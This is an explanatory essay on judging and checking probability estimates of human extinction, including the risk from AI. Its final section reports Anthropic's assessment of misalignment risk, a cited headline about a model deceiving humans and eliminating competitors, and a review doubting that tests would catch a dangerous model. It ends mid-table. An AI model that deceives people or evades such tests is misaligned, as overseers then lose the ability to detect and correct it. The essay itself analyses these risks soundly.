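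When a model multiplies probabilities, it also multiplies their errors. If each of six inputs is wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If all six errors are in the same direction, the factor is 11. That could easily happen, because the same person usually supplies all the inputs. Someone who overstates each of the six inputs by a factor of a little over two will turn a risk of 0.01% into a risk of 1%.

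## Reporting and using an estimate: one number, a range or words

Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. They let a government compare extinction with smaller, likelier dangers, although they don't predict how many people will die, since either everyone will die or nobody will. If extinction would kill the eight billion people now alive, mistaking a risk of 0.01% for one of 1% would raise the estimate from 800,000 expected deaths to 80 million.

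Suppose a ban on a dangerous line of research would halve the risk of human extinction, which would kill about eight billion people, and the money it costs could prevent ten million deaths elsewhere. If the risk is 1%, the ban prevents 40 million expected deaths and is worth the money. If the risk is 0.01%, it prevents only 400,000, and the money would prevent far more deaths elsewhere. The ban breaks even at a risk of 1 in 400.

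An adviser might think that 1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, but have to give the government one number.

| Summary | Risk | Expected deaths | Deaths the ban prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.505% | 40.4 million | 20.2 million |
| Geometric mean | 0.1% | 8 million | 4 million |

The ban passes only if the adviser reports the mean (0.5%) rather than the geometric mean (0.1%). Only the mean is the adviser's probability of extinction, but people who ask for a best guess may want the geometric mean, which is the middle of the adviser's opinion in orders of magnitude. A minister who hears only one of these figures won't know that the adviser had to choose between them.

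The minister also needs to know how unsure the adviser is, which the mean leaves out. Another adviser might be sure that the risk is 0.505%. Both would report the same number and favour the ban, for an expected net gain of 10.2 million lives. But the adviser who is torn between 1% and 0.01% should want to investigate first. If research could show which figure is right, the government would impose the ban only if the risk was 1%, gaining 30 million lives half the time, or 15 million on average. This adviser would therefore expect the research to gain up to 4.8 million more lives than an immediate ban, while the adviser who is sure would expect no gain from it.

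These sums count only people alive today. Some people also count everyone who might be born in the future, which makes the loss from extinction enormous. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God. If the loss is large enough, a risk of one in a trillion outweighs every ordinary concern just as a risk of 1% does, so knowing the probability no longer helps anyone set priorities.

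### Beliefs that are ranges

The torn adviser gave 1% and 0.01% equal weight, which produced a single probability. Many philosophers think weak evidence doesn't justify even the weights. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) presents their case before arguing against it. A stranger in the street pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There are no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to reason from, so 18%, 54% and 91% all seem arbitrary as the probability that the next object is toothpaste.

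The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2005 that the proper response to evidence like this is an imprecise probability, a range or set of all the probabilities the evidence doesn't exclude. For the bag, it might run from 10% to 80%. On this view, even a being with unlimited computing power would be wrong to settle on 54% given the same evidence. Philosophers have made similar claims about real questions, such as whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century.

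Anthony DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) defends imprecise probabilities and distinguishes them from ranges that people report because they distrust their own numbers. Someone who says "35% to 45%" may believe 40% but be unsure of that figure. Someone with an imprecise probability may give the same range because they see no reason to favour any figure in it over the others, and may still see none after years of study.

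### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that nobody can explain how a person with such a belief should act. Suppose Sally cares only about money, and her probability of rain tomorrow is the range from 10% to 80%. She knows she will be offered bet A and, immediately after, bet B.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

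If p is the probability of rain, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and bet B is worth 25p − 10. Bet A is worth taking whenever p is below 60%, and bet B whenever p is above 40%, so anyone with a single probability will want at least one of them. For Sally, each bet gains money on average at one end of her range and loses money at the other. If that makes each bet optional, she may refuse both and give up the $5 that the two together guarantee, which Elga considers plainly irrational.

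Elga then rejects several ways of rescuing Sally:

- She could bet as if her probability were 45%, the midpoint of her range. She would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. But if her evidence is too weak to fix a probability, it should also be too weak to fix a price.
- Refusing bet A could narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, so that she then wants bet B. By the same logic, putting on a rain poncho instead of a suede jacket would make a person more confident of rain, although their choice of clothes tells them nothing about the weather.
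- When she refuses bet A, she could plan to accept bet B, or a rule could forbid the pair of refusals while allowing either one. But bet B offers her the same money whether or not she has just refused bet A. Since she cares only about money, Elga argues, reason can't require her to accept it in one case and not the other.

The philosopher Isaac Levi had already accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets in a case like this. Elga finds that implausible but concedes he has no further argument against it. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Sarah Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), even treats such sequences as evidence for imprecise probabilities. On Moss's account, Sally must act as if some number in her range were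 her probability, but she may use a different number later. She could refuse bet A as if rain were 70% likely and then refuse bet B as if it were 20% likely, much as someone might after changing her mind.

A commenter in a 2026 online discussion of Elga's argument, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, suggests that Sally should accept bet A, which rules out refusing both bets. If she refuses bet A, there is some chance that she will also refuse bet B. This reply avoids Elga's objection to plans because it applies before she has refused anything, when the prospect of bet B still affects what she can win. The drawback is that she must accept a bet that would have been optional if it were the only one offered.

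In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) rejects the principle behind such arguments, which is that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, not on what the person has already turned down. People who keep promises and stick to plans regularly break this principle, though it is natural for someone who cares only about money.

The replies make it hard to treat Elga's argument as decisive. Even if it succeeds, it gives little support to any particular estimate of extinction risk. Elga says that two perfectly rational people with the same evidence may be allowed different probabilities, as long as each is precise. One could assign extinction a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.0001. The argument is also about perfect rationality, so it doesn't show that a real forecaster's number contains any information.

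### How much a range leaves open

In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Jesse Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain at 0.50496847. Nearly everyone would find this silly, so Clifton infers that nearly everyone already accepts some imprecision and that the only question is how much. A commenter replies that 0.5 is just as precise, because both are single numbers. The commenter thinks the longer number sounds silly because using it implies that new evidence would hardly change the friend's view and that the extra digits matter to some decision. This explains the reaction at least as well as Clifton does. If the friend's number were exactly right, rounding it to 0.5 would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.000025.

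The width of the range can affect whether it settles a decision. DiGiovanni starts from maximality, the rule that one should prefer an option to another only if it has the better expected result under every probability in the range. The ban breaks even at a risk of 0.25%. If the risk could be anything from 0.01% to 1%, the ban is worthwhile at the top of the range and wasteful at the bottom, so the rule allows either choice. If the range runs from 0.3% to 1%, the ban is worthwhile throughout, so the rule favours it. A government can therefore sometimes act on a range without choosing a number from it.

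But lowering the bottom of that range from 0.3% to 0.2% would make the ban optional again. DiGiovanni admits that the ends of a range are partly arbitrary, and argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number. That may be true of the belief, but it doesn't help a minister whose choice depends on where the adviser happened to put the lower end.

A range can also leave a decision unchanged when new evidence arrives. DiGiovanni's example is an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, whose nearly 34,000 signatures are slight evidence in favour of a pause. Suppose the total rises to 40,000. Someone who had thought a pause exactly as likely to raise existential risk as to lower it should now lean towards a pause, but someone with a wide range would adjust every probability in it a little and still be unable to say which is more likely.

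In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni concludes from this that people understand the effects of their actions on the distant future too poorly for concern for everyone's welfare to favour any action over any other, though rules such as honesty still can. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that people also lack precise models of everyday decisions, yet aren't helpless in making them. DiGiovanni replies that the best everyday choice is usually the same however one fills in the unknown details. For example, using the pavement is safer than wandering blindly in the road under any sensible set of probabilities.

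That reply suggests a reasonable test for extinction estimates, which is to vary the details nobody knows and see whether the advice changes. If 1% and 0.01% are both reasonable estimates, the ban fails this test, but a cheaper measure might pass.

Ranges are also harder to check than single numbers. A forecaster who says "between 0.01% and 1%" may be more honest than one who says "0.5%", but is harder to hold to account. For single numbers, the Brier and logarithmic scoring rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a theorem that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise beliefs. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) treats choosing a report as a decision. A forecaster whose belief is a range may be unable to rank two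 possible reports.

### Keeping the number and stating its resilience

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2023) recommends giving the exact number and saying how far it might move. A forecaster who thinks the chance of famine in South Sudan is 12% can say "12%, but with another five hours' work I'd expect to move by six points" instead of rounding to 10%. The forecaster can also compare the estimate with what better forecasters would say: "12%, but I'm 95% sure that the superforecasters' median would be between 0% and 45%".

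Lewis also gives reasons not to round besides the loss of accuracy. An analyst who puts the rounded 10% into a larger calculation starts with a figure one sixth too low. If the analyst's recommendation changes when 12% becomes 10%, the estimate is worth researching further. If more research is impossible, the unrounded number is still the best one available. Forecasters can also check statements about resilience by doing the five hours' work and seeing how far their estimates move. But listeners often take an unrounded number as a sign of expertise, and may remember the 12% but not the warning attached to it.

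For a small probability, it is more natural to describe the possible movement as a factor. Such a statement has a consequence that many people would miss. Nobody can rationally expect their estimate to rise on average, because they should then raise it now. Suppose more study will either multiply an estimate p by k or divide it by k, and let q be the chance that it goes up. Then

q × kp + (1 − q) × p/k = p

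which gives q = 1/(k + 1). If the factor is two, the estimate has a one in three chance of doubling and a two in three chance of halving. If the factor is ten, the chance of a rise is only one in eleven. So someone who calls a small estimate "uncertain by a factor of ten either way" should usually expect it to fall.

Resilience is only one aspect of confidence. Jeffrey Friedman, who led the rounding study, and the economist Richard Zeckhauser distinguish three: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree, and how much new information would change the estimate. Lewis's "another five hours" measures responsiveness to new information, and the comparison with superforecasters gives some indication of the range of opinion, but neither describes how reliable the evidence is.

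An estimate can be stable even when the evidence for it is weak and reasonable opinions vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that AI risk forecasts have both of these weaknesses, yet new information may not change the forecasts much. Few people changed their minds in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters mostly keep the views they started with because there is so little evidence that could change them. A forecaster in that position could truthfully say that another month's work would hardly change the estimate, which would make it sound as solid as an astronomer's. Anyone who reports an estimate's resilience should therefore also explain why the estimate is stable.

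### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it has to explain any probability it relies on, and the forecaster has to supply the explanation. They say this matters most when a policy is burdensome and the burden falls on a few groups. For example, restricting the open release of AI models would hurt the people and companies who stand to benefit from them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using such forecasts privately.

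Narayanan and Kapoor also say that experts tend to turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears, because few people can reason with very small probabilities and most put them in categories such as "insignificantly small". They would rather drop the "charade of quantification". They praise the bluntness of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and gave no probability, though they strongly disagree with what it says.

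This describes only one way of using numbers. A minister who compares an estimate with a break-even point, such as 1 in 400 for the ban, is using the number itself rather than turning it back into a vague fear. But very few public statements about p(doom) include a break-even point.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore a warning about it. People can't wait for objective probabilities before choosing, because doing nothing is also a choice. Risk managers routinely work with imprecise and disputed probabilities that they draw from experts' qualitative judgements.

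Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, and argued for hours against launching. Their managers agreed at first but gave way under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle exploded on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the rate at around 1 in 100.

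These two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and the engineers' figure proved closer. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost the shuttle on two of them, or about 1 in 68. So judgement can sometimes get the order of magnitude of a small probability right when the official figure is badly wrong. But the engineers knew the machine, and it had already flown more than 20 times. As Price acknowledges, experts on AI risk are much less directly connected to the systems they worry about.

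Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial flying, about one per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. Risks of 1% and 0.01% are both unacceptable by that standard, since even 0.01% is a thousand times too high. Either risk is high enough to justify paying attention to it, but only 1% is high enough to justify the ban.

Price concludes that people who want to set the risk aside bear the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want to restrict others. Price draws a comparison with criminal courts, which put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so harmful, but that comparison also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's position. The two views are compatible if a weak case justifies research and monitoring but coercion requires a stronger one. They conflict when a government has to decide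 on a restriction before better evidence is available, because refusing the restriction also exposes people to a risk they never accepted.

Price also considers the objection that an improbable but sufficiently terrible story could block almost anything. Price replies that experts have to filter such stories, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This reply relies on the intuitive estimates whose order of magnitude is disputed.

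A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises another problem with using p(doom) in policy. A government needs to know how much a measure would reduce the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. For asteroids, analysts can estimate the risk if nobody does anything and then subtract the effect of a deflection mission. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems anyway in order to sell them. The claim that the ban would halve the risk is therefore a second intuitive estimate, and an error in it changes the result as much as a proportional error in p(doom) would.

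### Whether precaution needs probabilities

Some writers on risk would base precaution on the kind of danger rather than on a forecast. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo used the COVID-19 pandemic to argue in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) that single forecasts are misleading when a variable is fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous cases dominate the total.

Tetlock and colleagues reply that this kind of precaution depends on probabilities that nobody states. Taleb's group accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous, and would reserve precaution for systemic dangers that can multiply. But someone still has to decide how improbable a story must be before society can ignore it. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening story can veto genetically modified crops or a particle collider. Preparing for every danger would also be extremely expensive.

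Tetlock and his co-authors separate the skill of telling real threats from false ones, which forecasters supply, from the choice of when to sound the alarm, which belongs to policymakers. They illustrate the trade-off with hypothetical curves loosely based on tournament results:

| Real threats caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
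| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

A government that wants to catch 99% of threats would treat 90% of harmless cases as dangerous if it used superforecasters and 96% if it used regular forecasters, so forecasting skill helps a little.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answer that forecasting whether a disaster will pass some threshold is different from forecasting the harm. Let P(K) be the probability that more than K people die. The contribution of such disasters to expected deaths is

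G(K) = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards

The integral adds the expected deaths beyond the threshold, and its size depends on the tail index α, which describes how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills more than ten million people, so the first term is 100,000. If P(x) falls in proportion to 1/x^α and deaths can't exceed eight billion, the total is about 290,000 when α is 1.5 and 5.6 million when α is 0.5. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the 1% and differ by a factor of 19 about the expected deaths. Taleb and his co-authors put the tail index for pandemics and wars well below 1.

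Extinction is an exception to this argument. If the threshold is the death of everyone alive, the integral has no further deaths to add, so expected deaths equal the probability multiplied by eight billion. The argument is much stronger for forecasts of smaller catastrophes, or for calculations that include future generations.

Precaution still requires probabilities. Taleb and colleagues want decisions to reflect the shape of the whole distribution, which is itself made up of probabilities. In the pandemic example, an α of 0.5 implies a 0.035% chance that everyone dies, and an α of 1.5 implies a chance 800 times smaller. Someone has to judge which value applies to pandemics of a size nobody has observed. That is a judgement about probability, as Tetlock's group argues, but Taleb's group is right that success on yes-or-no questions about next year doesn't show that anyone can make that judgement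 well.

Both groups also ask what a better estimate would change. Taleb and colleagues challenge Tetlock to show that moving the probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done differently in 2019 if the probability of a pandemic the following year had gone from 1% to 10%. These examples are compatible, because a revision matters if it changes which action is best, and a tenfold revision is much more likely to do that than a revision of two percentage points.

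### Two reports on a risk of 1 in 300

Suppose an analyst estimates that an engineered pathogen has a 1 in 300 chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Someone who trusts intuitive numbers should report more than the fraction:

| Item | What the analyst reports |
|---|---|
| Event | An engineered pathogen kills every human being by the end of 2100 |
| Estimate | 1 in 300, or 0.33%, as a mean |
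| Basis | About a one in three chance that the risk is close to 1%, and a two in three chance that it is close to 0.01%; no past cases; both weights are judgements |
| Resilience | Another month of study would probably double or halve the estimate |
| Range of opinion | Other well-informed analysts say anything from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100,000 |

Giving both a fraction and a percentage is a small precaution, since the form of a number affects how people understand it. The line on resilience can change what the government does. At 1 in 300, the ban from the earlier example would prevent 13.3 million expected deaths against a loss of ten million, a net gain of 3.3 million. But a month's study has a two in three chance of lowering the estimate to 1 in 600, at which the ban isn't worthwhile, and a one in three chance of raising it to 1 in 150, at which the net gain is 16.7 million. Waiting for the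 study and then deciding gives an average gain of 5.6 million. The government should wait, unless a month's delay would add more than about 2.2 million expected deaths.

A sceptic would not publish the 1 in 300, and might instead write that extinction from an engineered pathogen is possible, that nobody has a sound way to calculate its probability, and that certain developments would make it more likely. Replacing numbers with words makes skilled forecasters less accurate on ordinary questions, but a sceptic doubts that this number has any accuracy to lose. However, the wording does not help a government choose between a cheap measure and an expensive one.

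The government can instead use a wide range, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and test each measure at both ends. The table uses invented figures to compare the ban with two cheaper measures. Screening orders for synthetic DNA removes 10% of the risk. Disease surveillance removes 1% of it and prevents 150,000 deaths from ordinary epidemics.

| Measure | Deaths the money could prevent elsewhere | Prevented if the risk is 1 in 10,000 | Prevented if 1 in 300 | Prevented if 1 in 100 |
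|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ban | 10 million | 400,000 | 13.3 million | 40 million |
| DNA screening | 50,000 | 80,000 | 2.7 million | 8 million |
| Disease surveillance | 100,000 | 158,000 | 417,000 | 950,000 |

Screening and surveillance are worthwhile across the whole range, so the government can adopt both without settling whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%. Only surveillance meets the stricter standard that Narayanan and Kapoor propose, which is that a policy should help on balance even if the risk is negligible.

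Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks whether policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. If the risk is 1%, screening and surveillance together leave at least 89% of it, or about 71 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond faster to new evidence, so a sceptic's report should name the findings that would make the government reconsider the ban.

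## Checking estimates of events that cannot be scored

An analyst who puts the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1 in 300 will probably never learn whether that estimate was good. Other people can still look for signs of error by comparing it with the analyst's other answers and with risks they understand better, or by asking what it implies about the next few years.

### Asking for the same belief twice

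A researcher can repeat the question a few weeks later without showing the analyst the first answer. If the two answers differ by a factor of three, and nothing relevant has happened in between, at least one of them is wrong. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence, because people remember their numbers, especially ones they have published. Hiding the question among fifty others makes the analyst less likely to recall the first answer.

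The researcher can also change the scale. Doing so moved the public's median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000. A forecaster can convert 0.33% into 1 in 300 by arithmetic, without reconsidering the risk, so it is better to disguise the conversion. One way is to ask how sure they are that no such pathogen will wipe out humanity. An answer of "99%" implies a risk of 1%, three times the original figure. People may round 99.67% down to 99% without noticing, even if they would never round 0.33% up to 1%.

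If a forecaster's answers differ widely, the number depends mostly on when and how somebody asked. If they agree, the forecaster's belief is stable but could still be wrong.

Adding up the risks from separate causes tests several estimates at once. Humanity can go extinct only once, so if each possible extinction is assigned one main cause, the risks from all the causes should add up to the total risk. Suppose an analyst puts the total risk by 2100 at 0.5%. On another day, the same analyst gives 1 in 300 for engineered pathogens, 1 in 200 for AI, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and for everything else. These add up to 1.03%, about twice the total. The analyst probably judged each cause separately, without checking the sum against the total. A matching sum would prove little if the analyst had chosen the figure for "everything else" to make it match.

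### A yearly risk that conflicts with a century risk

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% over the next year and 1% over the next hundred years. Humanity survives the century only if it survives every year, so a constant yearly risk of 0.1% gives a century risk of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

A 1% risk over a century corresponds to a constant yearly risk of about 0.01%, so the two answers imply yearly risks that differ by a factor of ten.

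The forecaster can fairly object that the risk may not stay constant. The table shows what different trends would imply.

| Yearly risk, starting at 0.1% | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 20 years | about 59% |
| Stays constant | 9.5% |
| Halves every 20 years | 2.8% |
| Halves every 6.6 years | 1% |

Assuming a steady decline, the yearly and century estimates are consistent only if the risk halves every six or seven years, starting now. A forecaster might believe that, perhaps because they expect defences to improve very quickly. But one who mainly fears AI systems that nobody has built yet should expect the risk to rise first, and would have to change one of the estimates. A century estimate lower than the yearly one is inconsistent under any trend.

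Passing this check is not evidence of how high the risk is. Anyone who expects the check can pass it with a calculator, so it works best on people who aren't told about it in advance.

### Comparing the event with known risks

Someone with no feel for a probability of 0.33%, or 1 in 300, may still be able to say which of two events is more likely. If the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen is 1 in 300, such an extinction is about 20 times as likely as a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting Earth this century, and about a third as likely as an American dying in a car accident over a lifetime. An analyst who rejects either comparison doesn't believe the 1 in 300 estimate or has misjudged the known risk.

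The list of comparisons can influence the answer, so different people should get different lists. One group could rank extinction among events with probabilities from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, and another could use a list from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million. If both groups place extinction near the same probability, they are probably expressing a belief about it, but if both place it second from the bottom, they are probably responding to the list.

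A researcher can withhold the known frequencies of some events and check whether a forecaster ranks the events correctly from least to most frequent. If the forecaster can't order risks whose frequencies differ by a factor of a hundred, there is little reason to trust their estimate of an unknown risk. But a good result may only show that the forecaster remembers news reports and accident statistics, which don't exist for extinction.

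Resolvable questions are a stricter test. A tester with about a thousand independent ones could get fairly good evidence of whether a forecaster can tell 1% from 0.01%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* also proposes simulated worlds in which forecasters would practise making judgements below 1% and learn to distinguish systems that correct themselves from systems in which a small disturbance can grow out of control. That skill seems more relevant to forecasting extinction than knowing how many people die of bee stings. Success in a simulation would not show that the real world behaves the same way, because the simulation's designers decided how often disturbances grew out of control.

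### Forecasting the events that should come first

Forecasters can also predict events that should precede a catastrophe, and say in advance how each would change their estimate of the risk. Hickman uses the example of a cyberattack on the US power grid and considers two people. One is the sceptic whose figures turned out to be inconsistent. The other is a worried person who starts with an estimate of 10%, thinks the attack is 80% likely, and would raise the estimate only to 10.2% if it happened.

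By Bayes' rule, the chance that the attack happens if the catastrophe does is the risk of catastrophe after an attack, times the chance of the attack, divided by the current risk of catastrophe. The sceptic's figures give 1,000%, which is impossible. Hickman calls the sceptic's change tenfold, but going from one in a million to one in a thousand is a thousandfold change. The example does work with a tenfold rise.

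| | Sceptic as described | Sceptic with a tenfold rise | Worried person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 10% |
| Chance of the attack | 1% | 1% | 80% |
| Risk if the attack happens | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10.2% |
| Chance of the attack, given a catastrophe | 1,000% | 10% | 81.6% |
| Risk if the attack doesn't happen | below zero | 1 in 1.1 million | 9.2% |

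Learning that an event with prior probability P(A) has happened can multiply an estimate by at most 1/P(A). For the sceptic, that limit is a factor of 100, reached only if AI could never destroy humanity without such an attack coming first.

Whether the attack happens would do more to show which forecaster predicted better than to change either one's mind. The worried forecaster gives an attack 80 times the probability that the sceptic does, while the sceptic gives no attack about five times the probability that the worried forecaster does. But the result would only test their skill at forecasting cyberattacks, and the only scores so far show no link between short-run accuracy and views about long-run risk. Someone could predict every early event correctly and still be wrong about the last step, from a damaged civilisation to extinction.

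Choosing good indicators is itself difficult. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* suggests ranking them by an "Evidence Ratio", calculated from a panel's forecasts of a catastrophe X with and without an earlier event A:

Evidence Ratio = |mean P(X | A) − mean P(X | not A)| / average standard deviation

Suppose forecasters give X an average probability of 4% if A happens and 1% if it doesn't, with standard deviations of 2 points and 1 point respectively. The difference between the averages is 3 points and the average standard deviation is 1.5 points, so the ratio is 2, ignoring a small constant that the full formula adds to the denominator. If A is irrelevant to X, such as the Red Sox winning the World Series, the ratio should be close to zero.

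An indicator with a high ratio is of little use if the event is very unlikely. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the estimated risk of nuclear extinction, but *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* suggests its probability is below 0.001%. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are perhaps 1% to 10% likely but would hardly affect the estimate. The most useful indicators are more likely than the attack and would change the estimate more than the skirmishes. The ratio measures only how much the panel's opinions would change, so a panel that shared a mistaken theory could produce a very high ratio.

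Announcing an indicator in advance makes it harder to explain the result away, but people can still disagree about whether it has appeared. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for models that could automate research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its safety policy since the previous report. An indicator is a much better check if it specifies what will be measured, who will measure it, and what result counts as a yes.

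### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. Everyone gets a score within days, even on a question about 2100. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used this kind of payment for its long-range questions.

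Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce honest forecasts. If all the forecasters expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

However, an inaccurate answer can also be a Schelling point. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) imagine three people who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable, since nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and expects that anyone who does it will reach the same answer,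 only 500 million remains stable.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and offered each group five prizes of $100. In one group the prizes went to the most accurate forecasters, in another to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and in the third to people drawn at random. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

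| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (17 people) | −0.87 | −0.82 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Paid at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the main measure, forecasters who tried to match the panel did as well as those who tried to predict the truth, and on the other measure they did slightly worse. Both groups clearly beat the one paid at random. But the superforecasters in the study were competing for a prize based on real outcomes, which tied their forecasts to reality. Two teams predicting each other's views on extinction would not have that tie.

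A second study was closer to real use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths with and without 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Their pooled median forecast for that year without any new policy was 280,000 deaths, while the reported total was just under 379,000. That total was near the 75th percentile of their forecasts, so an error of that size isn't surprising, but the teams' agreement was more impressive than their accuracy. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported estimates that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average.

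Neither study involved tiny probabilities. The payment rule would also need to change for them, because it penalises the squared distance from the target. Like the Brier score, it therefore gives almost the same penalty to estimates of 0.01% and 1%. Measuring the distance in log-odds would fix this.

### Published medians as a focal point

The tournament's medians are now public, so anyone who has to predict what superforecasters think about extinction from AI by 2100 can write 0.38% without considering the question. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* acknowledges that the method fails unless organisers block lazy shortcuts, and calls it critical that participants can't know one another's starting views.

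The model that Karger and colleagues use to defend the method can show how serious this is. In it, forecasters care partly about the truth and partly about a prize for being close to everyone else's average. If each has only private, unbiased evidence, their own best estimate is also their best guess of the average, so they report it. A published median changes this:

1. Let m be the published median and s the value that a forecaster's private evidence suggests. Suppose someone who cared only about the truth would give them equal weight and answer ½s + ½m.
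2. Suppose everyone in fact answers ks + (1 − k)m. The forecaster's best guess about other people's private evidence is ½s + ½m, so they expect the average answer to be (k/2)s + (1 − k/2)m.
3. Let a be the share of the forecaster's motivation that comes from the truth, with the rest coming from the prize. The best answer mixes the two targets in those proportions, so k = a/2 + (1 − a)k/2.
4. Solving for k gives k = a/(1 + a).

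Someone who cares only about the truth gives their own evidence a weight of 50%. If nine tenths of their motivation comes from the prize, the weight falls to 9%, and if all of it does, everyone repeats the published median. The median contains information, so it is sensible to use it, but the prize makes people rely on it too much because the median also predicts what others will say.

Organisers could test for this by showing the old median to some teams and hiding it from others, or by asking about an event with no published estimate. If the teams that hadn't seen a median still agreed, the focal point would not explain their agreement. They could still share a misconception, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* concedes that no amount of agreement can rule that out.

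### A low risk stated in words

A risk needs checking even if nobody has given it a number. Anthropic assessed the chance that its models would cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means acting on goals their developers didn't intend. In its report, the company called undetected misalignment that is severe and pervasive "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

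One reader might take these phrases to mean 5% and 60%, which allows a risk of up to 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. Another might take them to mean 0.1% and 80%, which allows at most 0.02%. Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Readers can't tell from those words alone whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

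Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the claim for METR. They tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that the methods would have revealed a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

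Bayes' rule shows why that lack of confidence matters. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and safe models always pass the company's tests. How much a pass should lower that 1% depends on what share of dangerous models the tests would catch.

| Share of dangerous models the tests catch | Chance that a model is dangerous after it passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90% |
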